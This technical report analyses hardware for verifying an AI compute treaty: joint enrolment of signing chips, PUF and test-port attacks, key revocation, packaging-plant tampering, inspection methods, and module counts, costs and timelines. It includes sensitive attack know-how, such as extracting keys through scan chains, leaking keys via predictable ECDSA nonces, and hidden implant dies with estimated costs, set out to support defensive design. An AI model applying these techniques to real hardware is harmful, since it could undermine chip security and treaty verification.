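A physical unclonable function (PUF) gives a chip a secret, but someone still has to record which public key belongs to that chip, a step called enrolment. This information ordinarily comes from the manufacturing process, and an attestation service uses it to confirm that a key belongs to genuine hardware. Flashbots notes that users then have to trust the service not to issue fake certificates.

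In Petrie and Aarne's design, guarantee processors look up each other's public keys in a table before they exchange encrypted data, so a false entry could let an impostor into the cluster. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production should publish its own table of keys, which third parties could check for consistency.

No published plan describes a full joint enrolment, but one for a small signing chip could work like this:

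1. The two states pick a chip at random from a batch under joint seal and record its number.
2. They connect it, in a shielded room, to equipment that both have inspected.
3. The chip permanently disables its test port and then generates its key pair. It outputs only the public key and any helper data.
4. Each state sends the chip a random message and checks the signature that comes back. This shows that the connected device has the private key.
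5. Each state signs a record of the chip's number, public key and helper data, and publishes the record in its own table.
6. From then on, a report counts only if its key appears in both tables with both signatures.

The chip generates its secret key after the factory and the couriers have handed the chip over, so they have no key to copy. Neither state can register a computer program as a chip without the other's signature. If someone later replaces the chip, the replacement cannot sign valid reports.

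### What joint enrolment cannot prevent

If someone swapped the chip before the first step, both states would sign the replacement's key. They would have to rely on custody and inspection to prevent this. The prover could also move an intact, genuine chip to a workbench and feed it false data. The chip would then put valid signatures on false reports, so the states also have to secure its location and connections.

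**A biased random number generator.** A sabotaged generator can pass statistical tests and still produce numbers that its maker can predict. Dual_EC_DRBG, one of the two standards that the NSA allegedly weakened, was a method for generating random numbers. Both states could protect themselves by contributing to the key. In common elliptic-curve schemes, a public key is a private number multiplied by a fixed point *G*, so private numbers and public keys add up in the same way:

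(*x* + *a* + *b*)*G* = *xG* + *aG* + *bG*

The chip chooses a secret number *x*, and the states secretly supply *a* and *b*. All three parties commit to their public parts before revealing them. Anyone can then check that the chip's public key is the sum of those parts. If state A can predict *x*, it still does not know *b*. However, each state would have to give the chip a secret number that the other cannot inspect, and that number could trigger a Trojan. This method also does not carry over directly to the quantum-resistant signatures that Petrie and Aarne would prefer.

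A Trojan could leak the private key through an undocumented test circuit or through the chip's signatures. In ECDSA, a widely used scheme, the chip picks a new random number for every signature, and anyone who knows that number can calculate the private key. A rigged chip could pick numbers that its maker can predict, and every signature would still be valid. Other schemes calculate the number from the key and the message, so the same message should always produce the same signature. The states could check that the signatures match, but not that the chip used the agreed calculation.

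### Attacks on PUFs

Some PUFs can answer an enormous number of challenges. The verifier records the answers to some of them at enrolment and later repeats one of those challenges to check the device's identity. But the answers are usually related, so an attacker who collects enough of them can build a model that predicts the rest. Gao and colleagues report that such attacks have made it hard to guarantee the security of identity checks based on these PUFs.

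One response to this work is to limit the device to a fixed number of challenges, after which the owner has to replace it. A review of the field instead recommended deriving a key from the PUF and using it with ordinary cryptography. SRAM suits that approach because its cells are normally independent, so knowing the values of some does not help an attacker predict the others.

The prover has the chip in its building, so physical attacks are a greater worry for a treaty. Flashbots says that trying to read a PUF's fine structure would disturb it and destroy the key. Petrie and Aarne agree that a PUF is hard to scan passively, but they say that once the chip reads the secret, the secret passes along wires and sits in registers, where an attacker might be able to read it with a fine probe or a laser.

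They consider a PUF that can produce many keys, so that the chip does not have to read the same secret repeatedly. That does not help with a signing key that has to stay the same for years. They also suggest building the PUF into the enclosure, for example by deriving the key from the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in its walls. Breaking through the mesh would destroy the key before the attacker reached the wires. Unlike an alarm, the mesh needs no battery, but deriving a key from it may take seconds, so the enclosure would also need active sensors to stop a faster attack.

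### Revoking a key

Baker and colleagues leave as an open challenge how to generate keys securely when the verifier trusts neither the designer nor the manufacturer. To keep the designer from misusing its power to sign firmware updates in that case, they think the parties need a secure way to revoke keys. Many cryptographic systems already have one, so a stolen key need not be a permanent weakness.

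The designer's update key is more dangerous than any one chip's signing key, because it works on every chip of that design. The two states could revoke the update key before deployment and require both their signatures on any later update. Petrie and Aarne similarly want a guarantee processor to accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties approve it. A tap with fixed logic needs no update key.

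Revocation cannot repair flaws in code that is permanently written into a chip. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers often store a chip's first start-up code this way, and that researchers have found flaws in Apple's version that no update can fix. If such a flaw exposed the signing keys, the states would have to replace the chips.

Both states would revoke a chip's stolen signing key by marking it invalid in their tables from a certain date. But they would first have to learn of the theft, and Gemalto did not know who had attacked it until a journalist called almost five years later. Replacing all keys on a schedule, perhaps once a year, would limit how long an unnoticed copy stayed useful. A thief could also sign a report with a false date from before the revocation. If both states stored a hash of every report when it arrived, they could reject any backdated report whose hash was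 not on file.

The treaty would also have to say who may revoke a key. If the verifier could do so alone, it could make a compliant prover appear to have stopped reporting. If the prover could, it might revoke the key of a chip whose reports were about to reveal a violation. If both had to agree, either could block the revocation of a stolen key. One compromise would let either state suspend a key at once but require the prover to install an enrolled spare chip within a few days, while both sides examine the suspended one.

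## Packaging, assembly and test

Joint enrolment protects a signing key only if the two states enrol the right chip. Before the states receive a chip, other companies test the wafer, cut it into individual chips and seal each one in a package. Flashbots estimates that these steps may give as many as ten parties access to a chip. A state could therefore make a chip at home, or order it from a neutral foundry, and still lose control of it before delivery.

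### From wafer to module

1. A machine probes every die on the wafer and records on a map which positions passed.
2. A saw or laser cuts the wafer along the empty strips between the dies.
3. Another machine fixes each good die to a substrate, a small base with metal connections. It links the two with fine wires, or turns the die face down and joins it with solder bumps.
4. The plant covers the die with resin or a lid.
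5. A tester runs the packaged chip again, often at high and low temperatures.
6. A board assembler solders the chip to a circuit board, which goes into an enclosure to make the finished verification module.

A chip may go through more than 20 tests on the way, according to the Eisenhower School's *Warfighter Advantage* (2025), a study by students at the US National Defense University. The whole sequence takes several weeks.

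### Where the packaging plants are

Mainland China and Taiwan had nearly 60% of the world's packaging and test capacity in 2022, Southeast Asia had about 20%, and the United States had about 3%, according to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), a report by the consultancy BCG and the American chip industry's trade association, SIA.

Plant counts from July 2026 show a similar pattern. Contract packagers had more than 150 plants in China, more than 130 in Taiwan and more than 60 in Southeast Asia, according to SEMI's *Worldwide Assembly & Test Facility Database* (2026). Chipmakers' own packaging plants were more spread out, with more than 50 in Southeast Asia, about 45 in China and nearly 20 in the Americas.

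Companies based in Taiwan and China hold over 70% of the contract market, as Zeng (2026) reports in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*. ASE of Taiwan alone has more than 30%, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS. Amkor, which ranks second in Evertiq's *Chinese firms gain ground in 2024 top 10 OSAT ranking* (2025), is American, but most of its plants are in Asia.

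An American-made chip may leave the country for packaging before anyone can use it. Zuhair's *TSMC Arizona Chips Are Reportedly Being Flown Back to Taiwan For Packaging* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC sends wafers from its Arizona plant to Taiwan because it cannot get enough packaging in the United States. Even for American defence systems, more than 70% of packaging and test takes place in East Asia, according to the Eisenhower School. China has plenty of packaging and test plants at home, so this is mainly an American problem.

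The location of packaging could also affect a neutral foundry. China was able to block Nexperia's exports because a late stage of production took place there. Packaging in Malaysia could avoid this problem. It has more packaging capacity than any other country in Southeast Asia, and wafers from X-FAB's plant in Kuching would not have to leave the country. But TVBS describes Malaysia as the main place where Taiwanese packagers add capacity, and Intel also packages chips there, so the two states would have to check who owns a plant as well as where it is. India is another possibility, but DIGITIMES (2026) reports that its new packaging plants are still small and have only just begun exporting.

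### What a dishonest plant could do

A packaging plant could seal a different die in the package. If the false die calculated hashes correctly, neither side would notice the swap in ordinary use. The plant could also leave the genuine die in place and add a second one beside or beneath it to copy or change the data passing through the package's contacts. Inspectors who delayered the genuine die would then find nothing wrong with it.

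Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) reports Andrew Huang's estimates that such an implant would cost in the low tens of thousands of dollars as an extra die connected by wires, and in the middle hundreds of thousands in a package barely larger than the die itself. Any government could afford either. Huang's *Supply Chain Security Talk* describes a range of supply chain attacks, the cheapest of which cost a penny and take a few seconds.

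Even without adding anything to a chip, testers could pass altered chips, or report good ones as failures and keep them. A thief could practise attacks on a stolen chip, but the chip could not sign valid reports because the states would never have enrolled its key.

A few missing chips would be hard to notice from the failure rate. A lot of 25 wafers holds about 27,500 dies of the size suggested for a network tap. If 10% fail, the plant has 2,750 genuine rejects. Falsely failing another 20 would raise the failure rate only to 10.07%.

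Ordinary criminals already have the skills for some of this work. According to Conference Intel's *Perspectives on Trust in Hardware Supply Chains*, a summary of a 2025 talk by Huang, most attacks on hardware are frauds committed for profit, and these frauds are producing people who are very good at manipulating chips. Rejected treaty chips could end up with such people without either government planning it.

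### Why testers need the access that attackers want

A manufacturer has to find chips with accidental defects, and many defects are deep inside the logic. Suppose a tester wants to check the top bit of a 32-bit counter that starts at zero and goes up by one each clock cycle. The bit first changes after 2³¹ cycles, or about 86 seconds at 25 MHz. A scan chain, an extra path that links the chip's registers, lets the tester load a number just below 2³¹ and see the result almost at once.

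The same path can expose secrets. If the register that holds the signing key is part of the chain, anyone with access to the test port can stop the chip and read out the key. Reading out 256 bits at 25 MHz takes about ten microseconds. An attacker could also load a false value into the register that records whether two hashes match.

Designers can leave the key register out of the chain, but then the tester cannot check it in the usual way. They can add a built-in self-test, in which the chip generates its own test patterns and reports only whether it passed. This reveals much less to an attacker, but it also gives engineers less information when a chip fails, and both states would have to check that the self-test circuit does nothing else.

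### How to lock the test port

The simplest lock is a fuse that permanently disconnects the port after final test. Nobody can then reopen the port by stealing a password, but engineers can no longer use it to find out why a chip failed in service. A dishonest tester might also falsely report having blown the fuse.

Designers can instead run the test wires across the strips between the dies, so that the saw cuts the wires when it separates the dies. Inspectors can look for the cut ends under a microscope, which is more convincing than a tester's word. A good laboratory might reconnect the wires, though it would probably leave marks. Final test would have to rely on the self-test, because the wires are cut before the chip is packaged.

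Another method is a password or cryptographic key that reopens the port. This helps engineers diagnose faults, but anyone who has it can get into the chip. If every chip accepts the same password or key, someone who steals it can get into all of them.

More elaborate chips move through a fixed series of states. In the test state, the port is open and the chip holds no secrets. Before the chip generates a key, it enters a working state and closes the port. If it later fails, it can enter a repair state, but it must erase its keys before the port opens again. OpenTitan, the Google-led security chip, uses states like these.

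For a cheap signing chip, nobody should have the authority to reopen the port. Joint enrolment would close it permanently, and the two states could destroy any chip that later failed. A guarantee processor attached to an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars is harder to throw away, so its port could be reopened, but only after both states approve and the chip has erased its keys. In either case, neither the manufacturer nor the packaging plant should hold a master key.

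Both states can try to use the test port after it has closed, but a failed attempt shows only that the documented commands no longer work. Researchers reported reaching undocumented functions in the ProASIC3 chip through its test port. The designers of a treaty chip should therefore publish the whole test circuit, and inspectors should look for it when they delayer samples.

### Finding a tampered package

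Several checks leave the chip usable. Each works against some kinds of tampering and misses others.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray imaging | Extra or moved wires and solder joints | Thin silicon, a die with identical connections |
| Acoustic imaging | An extra layer, or gaps left by opening the package | A replacement die of the same size |
| Weighing | A large addition or the wrong package | A small extra die |
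| Transparent or exposed-die package | A die with a visibly different layout | Altered doping, parts hidden under the die |
| Serial number tied to a key | A swap after enrolment | A swap before enrolment |
| Sealed transport | Opening or replacement on the way | Tampering before the container was sealed |
| Counted scrap | Missing dies | A real die exchanged for a dummy |
| Testing by a second party | False test results | A dormant Trojan |

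X-rays show metal clearly but pass through silicon easily. Acoustic imaging, which records ultrasound echoes from the boundaries between materials in the package, can reveal a layer of silicon that an X-ray hardly shows, so using both methods is better than using either alone.

Weighing is the weakest check. A piece of silicon 1 mm square and 0.05 mm thick weighs about 0.12 mg, but it replaces resin that is almost as dense, so the package gains only about 0.02 mg. Untampered packages vary in weight by much more than that.

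An exposed die suits a treaty chip best, because inspectors can then photograph every finished chip in infrared. Inspectors would still have to enrol each chip's key to distinguish it from copies, because another die with the same layout would look identical.

The two states could count individual dies as well as wafers by numbering every position on each wafer. A second tester could probe the wafer again before it is cut to find any good dies that the first tester had failed. Existing standards cover part of the record-keeping. In *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) report that a participant at the NIST workshop pointed to industry standards for tracing wafers and electronic assemblies.

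These checks lose much of their value if someone can access the chip afterwards. Huang compares supervising assembly carefully and then using ordinary delivery to checking a program thoroughly and then sending it unencrypted over the internet. Schneier (2019) writes in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* that the NSA compromised Cisco routers during shipping to Syria's telephone company.

Tony Sager, a former NSA official, described a stricter rule for nuclear systems in an interview with the journalist Krebs (2018), which is that nobody ever has unobserved control over any part. He thought this rule was much harder to apply to other electronics because so much of the work has moved abroad. It would be easier to apply to a treaty chip if the two states packaged it themselves.

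### Packaging capacity in the United States

Companies in the US trusted-supplier scheme could package and test an American signing chip, but the scheme covers only 2% of the chips the Defense Department buys, according to the Eisenhower School. A participant in a 2022 IEEE meeting described a packaging plant in Bromont, Canada, as a trusted facility. The Bromont plant is just across the border from GlobalFoundries' plant in Vermont.

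Public money has gone mainly to advanced packaging, which puts several dies close together or stacks them. According to the Eisenhower School, the government has awarded more than $1.4 billion for its research and development, and the Defense Department has put $49 million into secure, low-volume packaging. Intel already packages advanced chips in New Mexico. Amkor's large campus in Arizona will take longer. The company had only broken ground there by February 2026, according to TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026), and a mid-2026 DIGITIMES report still describes the Arizona packaging hub as under construction.

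Small customers may not benefit much from the new plants. UT Austin's *CHIPS for Science* (2026) calls for broader access to advanced packaging for scientific instruments and other low-volume products. Limited access would matter little for a signing chip, which needs only ordinary packaging.

The United States could not quickly replace Asian plants for packaging guarantee processors that have to share a package with an AI accelerator. TSMC does most of this packaging in Taiwan, and Zeng says advanced packaging remains in short supply. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) also warns that combining dies from different makers brings new security problems.

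### Where joint packaging would help most

Packaging and testing a few thousand simple chips would not need a large plant. The probe station, saw, bonding machines and testers could fit in one guarded room, with staff from both states watching every step. A bonding machine that attached five wires a second could connect 25,000 chips, each with 100 wires, in about six days of continuous work.

A joint packaging room would add little where each state installs its own chip beside its rival's, because each can package its chip at home. It would come too late for FPGAs, which buyers normally receive already packaged. The FlexHEG plan for supervised production includes independent testing and randomly assigns chips to test sites, so joint packaging would extend those controls. A package containing one die from each state would require joint assembly, but the connection between the dies would still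 be hard to monitor.

Joint packaging would help most with a neutral foundry. Both states might accept the foundry's owner and location, but the wafers might then go to a packaging plant that one of them distrusts. If the states collected the wafers under joint seal and did the remaining work together, no other company would handle a loose die. Joint packaging would not reveal a Trojan that the foundry had already built in, so the states could also set aside whole wafers for delayering before the chips are cut apart.

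## Quantity, cost and time

The number of modules needed affects who could make them, what they would cost and how soon a regime could start. A single guarded room could package enough chips for a few thousand network taps, but fitting a module to every AI accelerator would take tens of millions of chips.

### How many modules a regime would need

About 20 million AI accelerators were sold from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025, based on the research institute Epoch AI's estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports. Its January 2026 figures add up to 20.7 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* later corrects the figure for one Amazon chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million, which lowers the total to 19.6 million. Data for the last quarter of 2025 were incomplete, and a full quarter at the same rate would add over a million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the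 estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They cover only the five largest designers and don't subtract retired chips.

The total has grown quickly since then. The research company DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to ship 25.95 million high-end accelerators in 2027, 64.5% more than in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*. That implies about 15.8 million in 2026, which would bring the total to around 36 million by the end of that year. The two organisations may not count exactly the same chips.

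Using one module per server would considerably reduce the number of modules. DIGITIMES puts 2026 shipments at 2.37 million high-end AI servers, according to 聯合新聞網's *今年全球AI伺服器出貨將破250萬台 GB300、Neo Cloud、OEM為關鍵* (2026), or one for every 6.7 accelerators. The forecast must count each tray in a rack as a server, because it attributes 42% of shipments, or about a million units, to Nvidia's NVL72 racks. Each rack holds 72 accelerators, so a million racks would hold about 72 million, more than anyone has ever sold.

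Cankaya's taps surround groups of a few hundred accelerators, and the table uses 300 per group. For AI server shipments in 2027, it uses the forecast of 4.65 million from DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026).

| One module for each | Sold by end of 2025 | Sold by end of 2026 | Shipped in 2027 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 20 million | 36 million | 26 million |
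| Server | 3.0 million | 5.4 million | 4.7 million |
| Group of 300 accelerators | 67,000 | 120,000 | 87,000 |

A treaty might not need to cover every AI chip. Baker and colleagues consider only rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a cheater could combine several clusters of around 5,000 chips for one large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Monitoring only the leading developers would miss much of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most probably had access to less than half of the total at the end of 2025.

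Starting with the newest chips would make sense. By the end of September 2025, Nvidia had sold about 2.3 million of its Blackwell accelerators. They made up about an eighth of all accelerators sold but more than a third of the computing power, according to Epoch AI.

The two sides would need different numbers of modules. Large North American cloud companies are expected to take 68% of high-end AI servers in 2026 and Chinese ones 4%, according to 聯合新聞網. If each state made the chips that monitored the other's data centres, China would have to make many times more than the United States. This is another reason for China to prefer a simple chip that its older plants can make.

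### Twenty million chips on old wafers

Take a signing chip 5 mm square, made on wafers 200 mm across, as an illustration. The usual estimate divides the wafer's area by the chip's and subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge:

π × 100² ÷ 25 − π × 200 ÷ √(2 × 25) ≈ 1,257 − 89 ≈ 1,170

The strips between the chips would slightly reduce the number that fit on a wafer. If 85% of the chips work, each wafer yields about 990 working chips, and 20 million modules need about 20,200 wafers.

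X-FAB's plant in Kuching can process roughly 30,000 wafers of this size a month. It could start the whole order in about three weeks if it turned away every other customer, or in about seven months if it set aside a tenth of its capacity. The order is about 0.3% of one month's worldwide capacity for 200 mm wafers, based on SEMI's figures. If each group of 300 accelerators shared one tap, the order would shrink to fewer than 70 wafers, or three lots.

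Old plants can therefore make enough simple chips for any of these regimes, but guarantee processors need more advanced manufacturing. If each processor needs 100 mm² of silicon at 5 nm and 80% of the chips work, a 300 mm wafer yields about 510. Making 20 million processors would then take about 39,000 wafers, which could otherwise supply the main dies for roughly 800,000 large accelerators. Chip companies would resist giving up that capacity, even if a government paid the full price of the wafers.

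### What a module would cost

The next table estimates the cost of 20 million small signing modules. It uses round, assumed prices rather than quotes from manufacturers, and the real prices could easily differ by a factor of two.

| Item | Assumed price | Total (US$ million) | Per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and evaluation | $10 million once | 10 | $0.50 |
| Mask set | $300,000 once | 0.3 | $0.02 |
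| Wafers | $1,000 each | 20 | $1.01 |
| Packaging and ordinary test | $2 per chip | 40 | $2 |
| Circuit board and connectors | $40 | 800 | $40 |
| Enclosure with tamper sensors | $60 | 1,200 | $60 |
| Joint enrolment and installation | $50 | 1,000 | $50 |
| Total | | about 3,070 | about $154 |

The wafers account for less than 1% of each module's cost. If a neutral or jointly supervised foundry charged ten times the normal wafer price, each module would cost only about 6% more. The two states can therefore choose a foundry for its trustworthiness, largely regardless of price.

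At Epoch AI's prices, the accelerators sold by late 2025 cost about $300 billion, or roughly $15,000 each on average, so a $154 module would add about 1%. The module would add 0.4% to the price of Nvidia's B300 ($43,000) and 0.6% to that of an H100 ($25,000), but nearly 4% to that of Amazon's Trainium2 ($4,000). These prices leave out servers and buildings, so the module's share of the cost of a whole data centre would be smaller.

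Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers might accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support. The signing module falls within most of these limits. It is also under Cankaya's 10% ceiling and close to his ideal of 1%, but it does much less than a guarantee processor. At 5 nm, a wafer might cost $17,000 and the design several hundred million dollars, which would bring the silicon and design to around $50 per processor. The enclosure would probably cost more than that, because it would have to surround the accelerator without blocking its cooling or network connections.

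Buying an FPGA for every accelerator would be far too expensive. At the $4,000 price that Cankaya and colleagues give for one suitable model, 20 million would cost $80 billion, more than a quarter of the price of the accelerators. One FPGA for every 300 accelerators would cost $268 million, or about $13 per accelerator. A dedicated chip would save most of that, but this is less than 0.1% of the price of the accelerators, too little to justify delaying a treaty while engineers design the chip.

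### The price of distrusting the factory

Inspection could cost far more than the chips. Suppose a saboteur has altered 1,000 of the 20 million chips at random. For a 95% chance of including at least one in the sample, the laboratory has to examine about 60,000. At the rate Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 90 nm chip, a chip 5 mm square takes about 407 hours, and the whole sample takes

60,000 × 407 ≈ 24 million microscope-hours

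One microscope running 8,000 hours a year would take about 3,000 years to do the work, so a treaty body with 1,000 microscopes would finish in about three years. At an assumed $100 an hour for equipment and staff, the work would cost $2.4 billion, about 120 times as much as the wafers.

The two states could reduce the bill in several ways:

| Inspection | Chips examined | Microscope-hours | Cost (US$ million) |
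|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample to catch 1,000 altered chips | 60,000 | 24 million | 2,400 |
| One chip from every wafer | 20,200 | 8.2 million | 820 |
| Random sample to catch 5,000 altered chips | 12,000 | 4.9 million | 490 |
| First sample, but only the most sensitive 1 mm² | 60,000 | 980,000 | 98 |
| Masks and wafers under joint control | 59 | 24,000 | 2.4 |

All five costs assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. The cost in the last row is low because the laboratory has to find only changes in the masks, and examining 59 chips is enough for that.

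Joint control costs little by comparison. A team of 30 inspectors, the limit under the INF Treaty, would cost $9 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each. Supervised production could therefore save more than $2 billion compared with buying chips from an unsupervised factory and relying on a strict random sample.

Replacing a module on each accelerator with taps that each cover 300 accelerators would reduce the inspection work only slightly. To hide 5,000 accelerators, a prover would have to alter 5,000 modules but only 17 taps. The laboratory would therefore have to examine about 12,000 modules, compared with 11,000 taps. Delayering would destroy those taps, which make up a sixth of the total, so a regime that relies on taps has even more reason to control production.

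### Guards and small data centres

Taps also need guards or other constant monitoring. If inspectors staff ten posts at a data centre day and night, with five people per post at $100,000 a year per person, the guards cost $5 million a year. That is about 0.3% of the price of the accelerators in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, but nearly 7% in one with 5,000. After two years, the cost of guards alone would exceed Cankaya's 10% limit at the smaller data centre.

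Cameras and alarms could replace many of the guards, and a small building needs fewer guard posts than a large one. Small data centres would still cost the most to monitor per accelerator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating AI chips in fewer places, partly so that fewer buildings need close monitoring. Governments could also exempt the smallest clusters, but a cheater might then combine them.

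### From design to deployment

A simple chip on a mature node might follow this calendar, if nothing serious goes wrong:

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Agree on a specification, design the chip and review it | 9 |
| Make the masks and the first wafers | 4 |
| Test the samples and qualify the chip | 5 |
| Make, package and enrol the main batch | 5 |
| Total | 23 |

The estimates are rough, but they fit what small projects have achieved. The German HEP team had a working security chip in about a year and a half, and wafer.space's first wafers spent 12 weeks at the foundry. Qualification checks whether a chip will last. A standard test runs samples at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or six weeks, and a failure can require a redesign. A second mask set and another batch of samples would add at least four months.

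Adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing accelerators would take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to two years for development and another year for mass production and retrofitting. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging the processor into an unused slot in the server or putting it in place of the network card. Either would avoid waiting for a new generation of accelerators, but an attacker could more easily disconnect a part added later.

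Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to build guarantee processors into all the leading accelerator designs. They allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on an Epoch AI analysis, for the new accelerators to make older ones useless for frontier development. If manufacturers began in January 2027, both steps would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if the stock of accelerators grew more slowly, because older chips would stay useful for longer.

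Rapid growth therefore helps a regime that can install its hardware in new accelerators, but it makes retrofitting harder. Based on the 2027 forecast, a retrofit programme that started a year late would have to cover about 26 million more accelerators. Some of them may be easy to reach. DIGITIMES reports that power shortages have left North American AI data centres with large stocks of unfinished equipment. Technicians could fit modules to this equipment before it is switched on.

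### What could be ready soon

If the United States and China reached an agreement within the next few months, they would have to begin without special chips. They could count accelerators, install cameras and interview staff. Baker and colleagues think these measures could provide some assurance with little preparation. The table gives rough times for the hardware that might follow, counted from the start of serious work.

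| Arrangement | Time to large-scale use | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA taps from each side | 6–12 months | Building and testing the tap, securing the site |
| Simple chips from each side's own foundry | About 2 years | Design and qualification |
| One simple chip from a neutral or supervised foundry | 2–3 years | Negotiating the design, access and ownership |
| Split fabrication | 3 years or more | Matching two manufacturing processes |
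| Guarantee processors added to existing accelerators | 2–3 years | Developing the processor and enclosure |
| Guarantee processors in new accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years | Redesign and replacement of older chips |

Only FPGA taps come close to Cankaya's target of weeks or months. They need no new silicon, and 67,000 is few enough that distributors' stocks and the vendors' normal output might cover it within a year. But the faster FPGAs that modern links require may be in short supply, and China would struggle to make its own. Nobody has yet tested a complete tap. Baker and colleagues warn that determined states could probably circumvent such monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress.

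Negotiation could take longer than manufacturing. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk took nearly 22 months to bring into use, and a similar delay for a mask inspection tool would almost double the schedule for a simple chip. The two states could save time by agreeing on the tool and a public chip design before settling the rest of the treaty. Engineers could then make and qualify samples during the talks, which would leave about five months of production after both governments signed.
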